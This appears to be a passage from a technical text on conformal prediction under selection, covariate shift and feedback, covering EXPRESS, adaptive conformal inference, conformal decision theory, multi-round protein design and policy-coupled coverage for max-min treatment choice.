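In 2024, Yajie Bao and co-workers proposed a solution that keeps a past case from the stream only if the current rule would select it and the rule in force when it arrived would have treated the new case the same way as the past one. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction*, by Yusuf Sale and Aaditya Ramdas, shows that this method does not guarantee selection-conditional coverage, contrary to Bao and co-workers' claim.

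A small made-up example shows the flaw. Suppose 5% of cases are unusual, and their prediction errors are always larger than those of routine cases. The agent acted on every case in half of the past weeks and only on routine cases in the other half. This week it acts on every case, and the operator knows the outcomes of all past cases. The nominal error rate is 10%.

If the new case is unusual, the method keeps every case from the unrestricted weeks but only the unusual cases from the restricted weeks. Unusual cases then make up 9.5% of the reference set. Since 10% of the errors may lie above the margin, the margin falls below the errors of all the unusual cases, and the bound always fails. If the new case is routine, the method keeps every case from the unrestricted weeks and the routine cases from the restricted ones, and the bound fails 7.6% of the time. The overall failure rate is 5% +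 0.95 × 7.6%, or about 12%. Calibrating on all past cases would have given a failure rate of exactly 10%, since the rules in this example don't depend on the data.

The mistake is to check each past case against the new case but not against the other past cases. When the new case is routine, an unusual case from an unrestricted week and a routine case from a restricted week both qualify. If the unusual case were the new one, the routine case from the restricted week would no longer qualify. The reference set therefore depends on which of its members is new, but the rank argument requires the set to be the same whichever member is new.

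Sale and Ramdas correct this with EXPRESS, which keeps a past case only if the current rule would select it and every earlier rule would have made the same decision about it as about the new case. In the example, EXPRESS calibrates unusual cases only on unusual cases and routine cases only on routine ones. It guarantees coverage given selection and the whole history of decisions, which also keeps the FCR at or below $\alpha$.

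A simulation compared the methods using 10 calibration cases from before the stream and 20 from the stream, with results averaged over a million runs. The nominal error rate was 40%, and the rules depended on how many earlier cases the agent had selected.

| Past cases kept for calibration | Kept the 40% error rate? |
|---|---|
| All | No |
| Those the current rule would select | No |
| Those that pass Bao and co-workers' test | No |
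| Pre-stream cases the current rule would select | Yes |
| Those that pass the EXPRESS test | Yes |

EXPRESS gave infinite intervals 17.7% of the time, because too few past cases qualified. In a simulation with a longer stream of 200 cases, the share of infinite intervals kept growing, because each new rule is another test that a past case can fail.

Using only pre-stream cases avoids this growth, but it also keeps the calibration set from growing, so Sale and Ramdas also tried two compromises. The first compares only the most recent decisions and uses only recent and pre-stream cases. The second builds one interval from pre-stream cases and another by EXPRESS, splits the error rate between them and reports their overlap. Both kept the guarantee and gave fewer infinite intervals. Adding the pre-stream cases to an EXPRESS reference set without the extra checks would break exchangeability again.

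All of these guarantees assume that the rules depend on the past only through earlier decisions to act or not. They don't cover an agent that changes its rule because an action turned out to be costly.

### Adjusting the error level after each outcome

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, needs no exchangeability. It starts from an ordinary conformal bound and changes the error level after each outcome:

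$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the bound failed and 0 if it held, and $\gamma$ is a step size. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.05, a failure lowers the level from 10% to 5.5%, which makes the next bound wider. A success raises it to 10.5%, which makes the next bound tighter. Nine successes offset one failure, so the level can stay steady only if one bound in ten fails.

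The guarantee follows from adding up the changes. If the level drops below zero, the agent uses an infinite bound, which can't fail, so the level rises again. If the level exceeds 1, the agent uses a bound so low that it always fails, and the level falls. The level therefore never goes more than one step outside the range from 0 to 1. After $N$ updates, this gives

$$\left|\frac{\text{number of failures}}{N}-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{N\gamma}.$$

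With a starting level of 10% and a step of 0.05, the failure rate after 1,000 updates is guaranteed to be within 1.9 percentage points of the target. With a step of 0.01, it is guaranteed only to be within 9.1 points. Larger steps give a tighter guarantee but make the bounds fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès recommend matching the step to how fast the environment changes, but an operator usually doesn't know this.

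The argument doesn't depend on where the cases come from, so it holds even if the agent looks for underestimated costs. If the agent updates the level only after cases it acts on, the same formula applies to those cases, with $N$ equal to the number of actions. In a simulated stream of 1,500 cases, Sale and Ramdas found that this method's FCR gradually approached the target. LORD-CI's FCR stayed below the target throughout, but its intervals were wider early on.

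Bounds can be very bad even when their average failure rate is correct. An infinite bound for nine cases and an absurdly low one for the tenth would give a failure rate of exactly 10%, but none of these bounds would be useful. More realistically, suppose 90% of an agent's actions are routine and their bounds fail 5% of the time, while 10% are novel and their bounds fail 55% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%, so the method does not adjust the bounds.

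Now suppose the agent learns to prefer novel actions and takes them 20% of the time. The failure rate rises to 15%, and the method widens all bounds until the average returns to 10%. Routine bounds could then be wider than necessary, failing only 2% of the time, while novel ones still fail 42% of the time.

An operator can track a separate error level for each group, and both failure rates then approach 10%. But if only 100 of 1,000 actions are novel, a step of 0.05 guarantees only that the novel group's failure rate is within 19 percentage points of 10%, which is ten times looser than the guarantee over all 1,000 actions. As with separate margins for each group, the operator also has to define the groups in advance, which is hard with a learning policy.

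Even when all cases come from one distribution, a constant step can leave the next bound's failure probability far from the target. Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025) address this in *Online selective conformal inference*. Their method, OnlineSCI, updates only after selected cases, in steps that shrink as those cases accumulate. It keeps the share of failures among selected cases close to the target for any sequence of data. If the data come from a stable distribution and meet some regularity conditions, each selected case's failure probability given the full history also approaches the target.

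OnlineSCI can also retrain its prediction model after every outcome, so it suits a learning policy better than methods whose rules can depend only on past decisions. In a test on electricity prices, the agent reported an interval only when the previous price was below a threshold. When adaptive conformal inference with shrinking steps was updated after every case, its intervals missed the selected prices much more often than the nominal 10%, while OnlineSCI's miss rate stayed close to 10%.

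OnlineSCI also allows the agent to act only when its current bound is good enough. Humbert and colleagues show that their guarantee for individual cases then has an unavoidable probability of failing. That guarantee also doesn't apply if the agent's own actions keep changing the distribution of cases, although the guarantee on the long-run average still does. Smaller steps also make the method adapt more slowly when the environment changes late in the stream.

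### Adjusting the decision rule itself

An operator may care less about whether a bound was right than about how much harm the action caused. Conformal decision theory therefore applies the same kind of update to the decision rule. Let $\lambda_t$ be a setting that makes the agent bolder as it rises, such as the highest cost bound at which it may act alone. After a decision with loss $L_t$ between 0 and 1, the agent changes the setting to

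$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\varepsilon-L_t),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable average loss and $\eta$ is the step size. High losses make the agent more cautious and low losses make it bolder. Adding up the updates over $T$ decisions shows that

$$\text{average loss}=\varepsilon+\frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_{T+1}}{\eta T}.$$

The average loss can stay well above $\varepsilon$ only if the setting keeps falling. Suppose the agent hands every decision to a person while the setting is below zero, and those decisions count as zero loss. The setting then rises whenever it is below zero, so it never falls below $-\eta$. Starting from a setting of 1, with a step of $\eta = 0.05$ and an acceptable loss of $\varepsilon = 10\%$, the average loss over 1,000 decisions is at most 12.1%.

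This limit holds even if the cost predictions are badly wrong, because the update uses only the losses that occur. But the agent needs a setting that is safe. If handing over a decision also caused harm, for instance through delay, the setting could keep falling without bringing the average loss down to the target.

The average also includes the decisions that the agent handed over. If it hands over 80% of decisions and causes the maximum loss in half of the rest, its average loss is 10% of the maximum. Updating only after the agent's own actions would count only the losses from those actions, but a setting below zero would then be permanent, because the agent would stop acting and never observe the low losses that could raise the setting.

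## Protein design: an algorithm that picks its own next experiments

A design algorithm creates its own cases, whereas an agent in a decision stream chooses among cases that arrive. A protein engineer measures the fitness (a property such as brightness or therapeutic effect) of some protein sequences and trains a model to predict fitness from sequence. An algorithm then searches for new sequences with high predicted fitness, and the engineer makes and measures them. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) studied how far the engineer can trust those predictions. Cost here is negative fitness, so the lower end of a fitness interval gives an upper bound on cost.

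They call the problem feedback covariate shift ("covariate" is the statistical term for an input). It arises in three steps:

1. The engineer draws sequences independently from some distribution and measures them.
2. The measured data determine a new distribution of sequences, through the model and the design algorithm.
3. The algorithm draws a new sequence from this distribution. Its fitness depends on the sequence in the same way as before.

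Past errors may not be a fair guide to new ones, even though the relation from sequence to fitness never changes. Exchangeability concerns sequence and fitness together, and it fails here for two reasons. First, the new sequences come from a different distribution, concentrated where predictions are high, and the model may be less accurate there or overestimate fitness more. Second, the new sequence depends on the measured ones. If noise makes one measured sequence look better than it is, the model fits that noise and the algorithm proposes similar sequences. If the new sequence had been among the measured ones, the model would have been different and the algorithm might have proposed something else.

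### Weighting past errors by the likelihood ratio

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, solved a simpler problem, in which the input distribution changes independently of the calibration data. Let $p$ be the old input density, $\tilde p$ the new one, and $w(x)=\tilde p(x)/p(x)$ their likelihood ratio.

Their argument modifies the rank argument for ordinary conformal prediction. Suppose we know the $n$ calibration cases and the new case, but not which of these $n+1$ cases is the new one. The likelihood that it is case $i$ is

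$$\tilde p(x_i)\prod_{j\ne i}p(x_j)\prod_{j}p(y_j\mid x_j) \;=\; w(x_i)\prod_j p(x_j)\,p(y_j\mid x_j).$$

The product on the right is the same for every $i$, so it cancels when we compare the cases. The probability that case $i$ is the new one is therefore proportional to $w(x_i)$, rather than $1/(n+1)$ for every case. The product cancels only if the relation from input to outcome stays the same.

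For a new input $x$, each calibration error gets the weight

$$p_i=\frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(X_j)+w(x)},$$

and the new case gets the remaining weight,

$$p_{n+1}=\frac{w(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(X_j)+w(x)}.$$

The new case's error is still unknown, so the method treats it as infinite, which doesn't affect whether the bound holds. To find the margin $q$, the operator sorts the errors from smallest to largest and adds up their weights in that order until the total reaches $1-\alpha$.

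The calibration errors have a total weight of $1-p_{n+1}$. If $p_{n+1}$ exceeds $\alpha$, this total is less than the required $1-\alpha$, so the bound is infinite. With equal weights, $p_{n+1}$ is $1/(n+1)$, which gives the familiar minimum of nine calibration cases for a 90% bound. With unequal weights, a finite 90% bound requires $w(x)$ to be at most one ninth of the sum of the calibration weights. That sum is about $n$, because the likelihood ratio averages 1 under the old distribution. An input can therefore have a finite bound only if the new distribution makes it at most about $n/9$ times as likely as the old one did.

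Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate the method with two groups of inputs whose frequencies change. The earlier example of a rare action whose bound always fails also has two such groups. The rare action's share rises from 1% to half of all cases, so the likelihood ratio is 50 for that action and about 0.51 for the others. With 99 calibration cases, one of them rare, a new case with the rare action has a normalized weight of 50/149.5, or 33%, so its bound is infinite. The bounds for the other actions become much too wide, because the single rare error has half of the weight and sets their margin too. The operator would need about 450 calibration cases to get a finite bound for the rare action.

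Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by airfoils. They resampled the test cases to favor some inputs, using a likelihood ratio that grew exponentially with a combination of two features. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90% intervals held 90.2% of the time without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, although coverage varied more from split to split because fewer cases determined the margin. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of calibration cases is

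$$\hat n=\frac{\big(\sum_i w(X_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2}.$$

The earlier normal example, in which costs and predictions are independent standard normal variables, shows how quickly this number can fall. Suppose an algorithm draws inputs with probability proportional to the old density times $e^{-\lambda\hat c(x)}$, where $\hat c(x)$ is the predicted cost. A larger $\lambda$ makes the algorithm favor inputs with low predicted costs more strongly. The table gives the text's own calculations for large calibration samples, and its last column uses the rule of thumb.

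| $\lambda$ | Coverage of the ordinary 90% bound | Margin after weighting | Cases needed to match 99 unweighted ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.81 | 99 |
| 1 | 72% | 2.81 | 270 |
| 2 | 45% | 3.81 | 5,400 |
| 3 | 20% | 4.81 | 800,000 |

Predictions for the chosen inputs average $-\lambda$, so the corrected bound averages 1.81 for every $\lambda$. This is correct, because no input in this example is better than any other. But even an algorithm that searches moderately hard needs thousands of calibration cases to get this result.

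### Recomputing the weights for each hypothetical outcome

When the same data train the model and calibrate its errors, weighting by a fixed likelihood ratio is not enough. The probability that a measured sequence was the new one depends on how likely the algorithm would have been to propose it without that measurement. In that case, the model would have trained on the other measured sequences and the sequence that is actually new. Its predictions, and therefore the algorithm's probability of proposing the measured sequence, would have depended on the new sequence's fitness, which is still unknown.

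Fannjiang and colleagues therefore try every plausible fitness. To build an interval for a designed sequence $x$:

1. Take a hypothetical fitness $y$ and add the pair $(x,y)$ to the measured data.
2. Set aside one measured sequence, train the model on everything else, and record its error on the sequence set aside.
3. Compute how likely the design algorithm would be to propose that sequence using this model, and divide by the sequence's probability under the old distribution. This is its weight.
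4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every measured sequence. For $x$ itself, use the model trained on the real measurements alone.
5. Keep $y$ if the error for $x$ is no larger than the weighted 90% quantile of all the errors.
6. Repeat for the other values of $y$. The values kept form the interval.

Their theorem guarantees coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ for any prediction model and any design rule, provided the rule does not depend on the order of the data and proposes only sequences that the old distribution could have produced.

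Retraining matters because a lucky measurement can change how likely the algorithm is to propose a sequence. Suppose it proposes sequences with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\mu(x)}$, where $\mu(x)$ is the predicted fitness, and a lucky measurement raises the model's prediction for its own sequence by 0.2. If $\lambda$ is 6, the model trained on all the data makes that sequence about $e^{1.2}$, or 3.3, times as likely as a model that never saw the measurement, ignoring the change in the normalizing constant. If $\lambda$ is 2, the factor is only 1.5. Fixed weights would therefore give too much influence to sequences with lucky measurements, which also tend to have large errors when the engineer sets them aside.

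With 96 measured sequences and 111 values of $y$, the procedure can require training 97 × 111 = 10,767 models. For ridge regression and Gaussian process regression, 97 models are enough because each prediction is a linear function of $y$.

An engineer with plenty of data can avoid the retraining by fitting the model on part of it and calibrating on the rest. Once the model is fitted, the design distribution doesn't depend on the calibration cases, so Tibshirani and colleagues' weights are valid.

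Likelihood ratios are hard to estimate in many applications. They are easier to estimate in protein design because the engineer chooses the design rule and often knows how the original sequences arose, for example by random mutations at known rates. Some algorithms improve a sequence step by step, without an explicit formula for the probability of each result, but Fannjiang and colleagues point out that the engineer can estimate these probabilities by running the algorithm many times.

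### Fluorescent proteins and virus shells

Testing a design method normally requires making the designed proteins. Fannjiang and colleagues avoided this by using a dataset of every possible design. It gives the measured red and blue brightness of all $2^{13}=8{,}192$ sequences that combine two fluorescent proteins differing at 13 positions. In each trial, they drew 96, 192 or 384 sequences at random, added simulated measurement noise, and fitted a ridge regression to the 13 positions and their 78 pairwise interactions. They then drew one new sequence with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\mu(x)}$, where $\mu(x)$ is the predicted brightness and a larger $\lambda$ favors sequences with higher predictions.

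They set $\lambda$ to 0, 2, 4 or 6. At 0, designs have the same distribution as the training data. At 2, a sequence with a predicted fitness of 1.5 is 7 times as likely to be chosen as one with a predicted fitness of 0.5. At 4 it is 55 times as likely, and at 6 about 400 times. The higher settings worked in that many designs at $\lambda=4$ and above had a blue fitness of around 1.5, while most of the original sequences were below 0.5.

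Across 2,000 trials per setting, coverage for blue fluorescence stayed close to the 90% target and never exceeded 92.4%. The intervals widened as $\lambda$ rose and narrowed with more training data. With 96 training sequences at $\lambda=4$, and with 96 or 192 at $\lambda=6$, many intervals contained the dataset's entire fitness range, so they were valid but of no use to the engineer.

Fannjiang and colleagues compared their method with fixed likelihood-ratio weights, not with unweighted intervals. The fixed weights often gave wider intervals and more coverage than necessary, especially with little data, high $\lambda$, complex features or weak regularization. These conditions all make the design distribution more sensitive to a single measurement. When that sensitivity is low, fixed weights have no guarantee here but approximate the method with less computation.

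The intervals also showed a difference between the two colors that the predictions alone did not show. As $\lambda$ rose, average predicted fitness rose for both. For blue, designs also became more likely to have an interval entirely above the fitness of one parent protein. For red, this probability fell once $\lambda$ exceeded 2, because uncertainty grew faster than predicted fitness.

The other experiment used far more data. Adeno-associated viruses can deliver gene therapy, but only if their protein shell assembles around the genetic material. The researchers had measurements of how well this works for 8.55 million sequences that varied at seven positions. They trained a neural network on all but a million, which they held out for calibration and testing. They then created design distributions with $\lambda$ from 1 to 7 and calibrated each on 10,000 sequences over 500 trials. A randomized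 version of the method, which in theory has exactly 90% coverage, came very close to 90% for every $\lambda$.

Almost none of the sets were infinite up to $\lambda=4$, but more than 17% were at $\lambda=7$. Infinite sets always contain the true fitness, so they raise average coverage. If overall coverage is 90% and 17% of the sets are infinite, the finite sets fail 0.10/0.83, or 12%, of the time. If half were infinite, the finite sets would fail 20% of the time. An engineer who makes only the designs with finite sets is therefore selecting a second time, which raises her error rate above the nominal one.

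The same applies if the algorithm draws a hundred designs and the engineer makes the one with the best lower limit. The guarantee covers a single random draw from the design distribution, but the best of a hundred draws has a different distribution, which also depends on the intervals.

These experiments support the method under favorable conditions. The researchers knew both input distributions, and the original sequences were drawn independently or nearly so. A laboratory's archive may not meet these conditions, since earlier projects will have chosen many of its sequences because they looked promising.

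### Several rounds of design

Engineers usually measure the new designs, add them to the data, retrain the model and design again. After the first round, the measured sequences are no longer independent draws from one distribution, so the single-round method loses its guarantee.

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extended the method to several rounds. They start from a general formula. Let $f$ be the joint density of the $n+1$ cases in the order in which they arrived. Suppose we know only the unordered values $z_1,\dots,z_{n+1}$, and let $F_i$ be the sum of $f$ over all the orders that put $z_i$ last. The probability that the last case was $z_i$ is then

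$$\frac{F_i}{F_1+F_2+\cdots+F_{n+1}}.$$

The denominator sums over every order of the cases. Weighting each error by this probability gives valid coverage for any joint distribution with a density. Exchangeability makes all the orders equally likely, so every weight becomes $1/(n+1)$. Exchangeability simplifies the calculation, but conformal prediction doesn't need it in principle.

The general formula is hard to use in practice because nobody knows $f$ in most applications and the number of orders is $(n+1)!$, or about $10^{37}$ for 32 cases plus a new one.

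Protein design solves the first problem and reduces the second. As before, the relation between sequence and fitness cancels, leaving only the probabilities with which the algorithm chose its designs, which the engineer knows. The initial sequences are independent draws, so their order doesn't matter. With $n$ initial sequences and $t$ rounds of one design each, the number of terms falls to $(n+1)(n+2)\cdots(n+t)$. For 32 initial sequences, this is 33 terms in the first round, 1,122 in the second and about 52 million in the fifth.

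Prinster and colleagues therefore approximate the weights by using only the design probabilities of the last $d$ rounds. With $d=2$, the fifth round takes 36 × 37 = 1,332 terms. The exact weights have a guarantee, but the evidence for the approximation comes from experiments.

They repeated the fluorescence test over several rounds and included the unweighted intervals that the earlier study lacked. They ran five rounds of design with ridge regression 1,000 times, starting from 32 sequences with $\lambda=8$. Unweighted intervals and single-round weights both fell below the target coverage. The multi-round weights with $d=2$ stayed above it in all five rounds, for both colors. The multi-round intervals were wider than the single-round ones in rounds 2 to 4, where the single-round weights lost coverage, and about as wide in rounds 1 and 5, where the single-round weights kept it.

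A second test ran ten rounds of design at $\lambda=5$, using a neural network with 32 training and 32 calibration sequences. The multi-round weights kept coverage at the target, with almost the same results for $d=3$ and $d=4$, but some of the intervals were infinitely wide. This is not surprising, because by the $n/9$ rule, 32 calibration sequences allow a finite 90% bound only for a sequence whose likelihood ratio is at most about 3.6.

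When Prinster and colleagues limited how strongly the algorithm could favor any one sequence, the infinite intervals disappeared and coverage stayed at the target. An operator can therefore get useful bounds by accepting a less aggressive algorithm.

They also tested algorithms that choose measurements for information instead of high fitness. At each of 70 steps, the algorithm measured the input about which its model was most uncertain. The multi-round weights with $d=3$ kept their coverage on every dataset, while unweighted intervals, single-round weights and adaptive conformal inference all lost it. Those three methods failed even though the algorithm did not favor low predicted costs, because it chose the inputs that its model predicts least well.

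### Steering the search with conformal sets

These methods put intervals around designs after an algorithm has chosen how to search. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (Stanton, Maddox and Wilson, 2022) uses conformal sets to guide the search itself. In Bayesian optimization, a probabilistic model predicts the outcome of each possible experiment, an acquisition function scores how useful each experiment would be, and the algorithm runs the one with the highest score. One popular score is an optimistic estimate of the outcome, which steers the algorithm toward inputs with little data, where its model is least reliable.

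Stanton and colleagues change the predictions that go into the score. They build a weighted conformal set for the outcome, spread a probability of $1-\alpha$ evenly over that set, and distribute the remaining $\alpha$ outside it according to the original model. This keeps the search in the region where the conformal guarantee is informative. That region ends where an experiment's normalized weight reaches $\alpha$, the same threshold at which a conformal bound becomes infinite.

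The approach is circular because the weights depend on which experiments the algorithm is likely to choose, that choice depends on the scores, and the scores depend on the weights. Stanton and colleagues start with all likelihood ratios equal to 1, simulate the algorithm's choices, and train a classifier to distinguish those choices from the existing data. They compute new likelihood ratios from the classifier's output and repeat the process. To save computation, they also assume that removing one measurement barely changes the scores, whereas Fannjiang and colleagues retrain their models to capture that change.

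In a simple three-dimensional test with known distributions, replacing the true likelihood ratios with estimates had little effect on coverage. The main test used two artificial functions with 20 inputs each. The ordinary Bayesian intervals looked reasonable on randomly held-out data, but their coverage varied widely on the experiments that the algorithm chose. An operator who validated them only on held-out data would have missed this failure. The conformal sets' coverage stayed close to its target on both kinds of data, and the search found outcomes about as good as those of the standard methods.

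Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't apply once the algorithm has collected some of the data itself. The multi-round theory of 2024 provides a guarantee in that case for sets with exact weights, but not for the whole procedure, which uses estimated ratios. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster and colleagues add that the approach controls only how often the sets miss, not other kinds of cost, and that the operator has to solve the circular problem because the search policy has no explicit formula.

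### Using the intervals to choose the policy

Fannjiang and colleagues recommend using their intervals to help set $\lambda$. For the virus shells, they suggest 4 or 5, where predicted fitness is higher than in the training data and few sets are infinite. But their guarantee applies to a design rule fixed in advance. If the engineer compares the intervals for seven values of $\lambda$ to pick one, this is the prescriptive use described earlier, which neither the single-round nor the multi-round guarantee covers.

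With seven settings and 10,000 calibration sequences, the resulting loss of coverage is probably small at low $\lambda$, as it is when an operator chooses among a few models with plenty of data. At high $\lambda$, a few heavily weighted sequences can determine the margin, so an aggressive setting can look safe by chance.

The engineer could try to close the gap by treating the choice of $\lambda$ as part of the design rule. Fannjiang and colleagues' theorem allows any rule that ignores the order of the data, including one that computes preliminary intervals and picks $\lambda$ from them. She would then have to repeat the choice for every measured sequence and every hypothetical fitness, and compute a new interval with the resulting weights. That interval would have valid coverage, but it could be much wider than the preliminary one that made the setting look acceptable. If she rejected the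 setting for that reason and chose another, she would again be using the intervals to pick the policy.

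## Treatments and e-mails: choosing the action whose prediction set looks best

A doctor could use prediction sets to make every treatment decision, whereas a protein engineer who compares intervals to pick a design setting uses them to influence the policy only once. For each treatment, a model predicts the set of outcomes the patient might plausibly have, and the doctor chooses the treatment whose worst plausible outcome is least bad. This is called the max-min rule because it maximizes the minimum utility. With costs, it picks the action with the lowest upper bound. Zheng and Jin work out which guarantee the prediction sets need for this rule to be safe.

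### Potential outcomes and three guarantees

Statisticians describe such decisions with potential outcomes. In each case, every action $a$ has its own outcome $Y(a)$, whether or not anyone takes that action. A patient has one outcome under surgery and another under medication, and the doctor only ever sees the outcome of the treatment she chooses. Let $C(x,a)$ be the prediction set for action $a$ in context $x$, and let $\pi(x)$ be the action that policy $\pi$ takes there. The sets could meet any of three guarantees:

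- Per-action coverage: for each action $a$ separately, $\Pr\big(Y(a)\in C(X,a)\big)\ge 1-\alpha$.
- Universal coverage: for every policy $\pi$, $\Pr\big(Y(\pi(X))\in C(X,\pi(X))\big)\ge 1-\alpha$.
- Policy-coupled coverage: the same inequality, but only for the max-min rule that the sets themselves produce.

Most earlier work on potential outcomes aims for per-action coverage, which is not enough for an agent that compares the sets. Suppose there are ten equally common types of patient and two drugs, and every patient recovers in exactly five days on either drug. Each prediction set contains all recovery times up to some bound.

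| Patient type | Bound for drug A | Bound for drug B | Max-min choice | Does the chosen bound hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 days | 6 days | A | No |
| 2 | 6 days | 3 days | B | No |
| 3 to 10 | 6 days | 7 days | A | Yes |

Each drug's bound holds 90% of the time, but the doctor picks each drug whenever its bound is false, so the bounds she relies on hold only 80% of the time.

Policy-coupled coverage doesn't imply per-action coverage either. Suppose we correct drug A's bound for type 1 to six days and add drug C, which always takes 20 days but has a bound of 15. Drug C's bound always fails, but the doctor never chooses drug C. The bound she chooses now fails only for type 2, so policy-coupled coverage is 90%.

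Universal coverage implies both of the others, because "always use drug A" is a policy and so is the max-min rule. The hardest policy to cover is one that takes, in each context, the action whose set is least reliable there. Universal coverage therefore requires

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_a \Pr\big(Y(a)\in C(X,a)\mid X\big)\Big]\ge 1-\alpha.$$

In the table, this average is 80%, so the sets fail this test as well.

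The implication is less simple when the sets come from a calibration sample. A method might guarantee coverage for every policy fixed in advance, but the max-min rule isn't fixed in advance, because it depends on the sets, which depend on that sample. Zheng and Jin therefore aim directly for coverage under the policy that the estimated sets produce.

### Why policy-coupled coverage is enough

If the chosen action's set contains the outcome, the outcome's cost can't exceed the worst cost in that set. The upper bound the agent relied on therefore holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This argument doesn't require the other actions' sets to contain their outcomes.

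Zheng and Jin also prove that no policy does better in the worst case than the max-min rule when the prediction sets are fixed and the agent knows only one thing about the world, that policy-coupled coverage holds. They judge a policy by the upper bounds on cost that one could promise for it. These bounds may differ between contexts but must hold in a share $1-\alpha$ of cases, and a lower average bound is better.

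The proof first shows that the max-min rule can always guarantee its own bounds, so its average is never worse than its highest bound in any context. Then, for any other policy, suppose every case has the context with that highest bound, and the policy's action always has the worst outcome in its set. The max-min rule already takes the action with the best worst case in that context, so the other policy can't guarantee anything lower.

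The theorem supports the max-min rule as a cautious way to use the prediction sets, but doesn't show that the rule finds good treatments. Policy-coupled coverage applies only to chosen actions, so an agent relying only on this guarantee has to assume that rejected actions could have any outcome. If a model gave an excellent drug an extremely wide set, the rule would never choose that drug, and coverage would not fall.

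Whether the max-min rule finds good treatments depends on how well the sets are designed. When the true distribution is known, the best sets with policy-coupled coverage lead to the same average promise as a direct search over all policies and promises. This is because we can build sets from the best policy and its promises. The set for the policy's action contains every outcome that keeps the promise, and the set for every other action contains all possible outcomes. With these sets, the max-min rule does at least as well as that policy.

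Requiring universal coverage doesn't worsen the best achievable guarantee. Wherever a rejected action's prediction set is less reliable than the chosen action's, we can replace it with the set of all outcomes, which can only raise the rejected action's upper bound and so doesn't change the choice.

### When one set serves every action

Zheng and Jin build on *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025), which studies a simpler problem where the agent's action doesn't affect the unknown outcome. For example, a patient's disease doesn't depend on the treatment the doctor picks. The doctor has a single prediction set of possible diseases and a table of each treatment's utility for each disease, and again picks the treatment with the highest worst-case utility over that set.

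Choosing among actions doesn't reduce coverage here. If the set contains the true disease, the bounds for all the treatments hold at once, so the chosen bound can fail only when the set misses the disease. This happens with probability at most $\alpha$, however many treatments there are. Coverage can fall when each action has its own outcome and prediction error, as in the earlier example with ten actions, where it fell to 60%.

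Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), fits the prediction set to the decision. RAC's set contains every disease for which the chosen treatment is good enough, whereas a standard set lists the most probable diseases. Including a rare disease has no downside if the treatment works for that disease too.

RAC also gives some patients more coverage than others. Let $\theta(x,t)$ be the highest utility that some action achieves with probability at least $t$ in context $x$. Asking for a higher $t$ makes the guarantee more reliable but the guaranteed utility lower. RAC puts a price $\beta$ on coverage and gives each context the level $t$ that maximizes

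$$\theta(x,t)+\beta t.$$

It then uses calibration data to set this parameter so that the sets contain the truth in at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of cases.

### Fixing the policy before calibrating the sets

Zheng and Jin extend this method to actions with separate outcomes and call the result Policy-Coupled Risk-Averse Conformal Prediction (PC-RACP). It needs a log of past cases, each with a context, an action and the outcome of that action. It also needs $\pi_0(a\mid x)$, the probability with which the old policy took action $a$ in context $x$. The operator splits the log into three parts:

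1. On the first part, fit a model of the outcome probabilities for each action. This gives an estimate $\hat\theta(x,t)$ of the highest utility that some action can guarantee.
2. On the second part, find the lowest price at which the levels $t$ average at least $1-\alpha$. This price determines an action for every context, and the policy is now fixed.
3. On the third part, keep only the cases in which the logged action is the one that the fixed policy would take, and give each a weight of $w_i=1/\pi_0(A_i\mid X_i)$.
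4. Find the lowest price $\beta$ at which

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf 1\{u(A_i,Y_i)\ge\hat\theta(X_i,t_i(\beta))\}}{\sum_i w_i+w_{\text{new}}}\ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $u$ is the utility, $t_i(\beta)$ is the level that the price gives to case $i$, and $w_{\text{new}}$ is the new case's weight. Build the new case's prediction sets at this price.

The fraction is the weighted share of matching cases in which the guarantee held, with the new case counted as a failure.

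The weights correct for how often the old policy agreed with the new one. Suppose half of all patients are mild cases and half are severe, and the new policy gives drug A to the mild ones and drug B to the severe ones. In the past, doctors gave drug A to 80% of mild patients and drug B to 20% of severe ones. Mild patients then outnumber severe ones four to one among the cases where the two policies agree. Weights of 1.25 for mild patients and 5 for severe ones make the two groups count equally. If the guarantee fails for 5% of mild patients and 25% of severe ones, the operator would see a failure rate of 9% without the weights, while the true rate under the new policy is 15%.

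These weights are right only if the recorded context includes everything relevant that influenced the old policy's choices. If doctors reserved drug B for severe patients who looked strong enough to tolerate it, and the records don't show who looked strong, the matching cases are healthier than the patients the new policy will treat. No weight that depends only on the records can correct this. When an operator doesn't know the old policy's probabilities, Zheng and Jin suggest estimating them, which adds another source of error.

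Without the second step, the method would be circular. The sets determine which actions the agent takes, the actions determine which past cases are comparable, and those cases determine the sets. For example, drug A might have a bound of 5.0 days and drug B a bound of 5.2. The agent chooses drug A, but calibration on past patients who took drug A raises that drug's bound to 5.5. The agent now prefers drug B, so the calibration no longer applies to the drug it chooses.

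Fixing the policy first removes this circularity, because the calibration cases then do not affect which actions the agent takes. For each new patient, the prediction set has to cover only the outcome of the policy's action. The matching cases differ from new ones only in how likely the old policy was to take that action, so the weighted rank argument from protein design applies. Zheng and Jin prove that the resulting sets have policy-coupled coverage of at least $1-\alpha$, even if the model is wrong.

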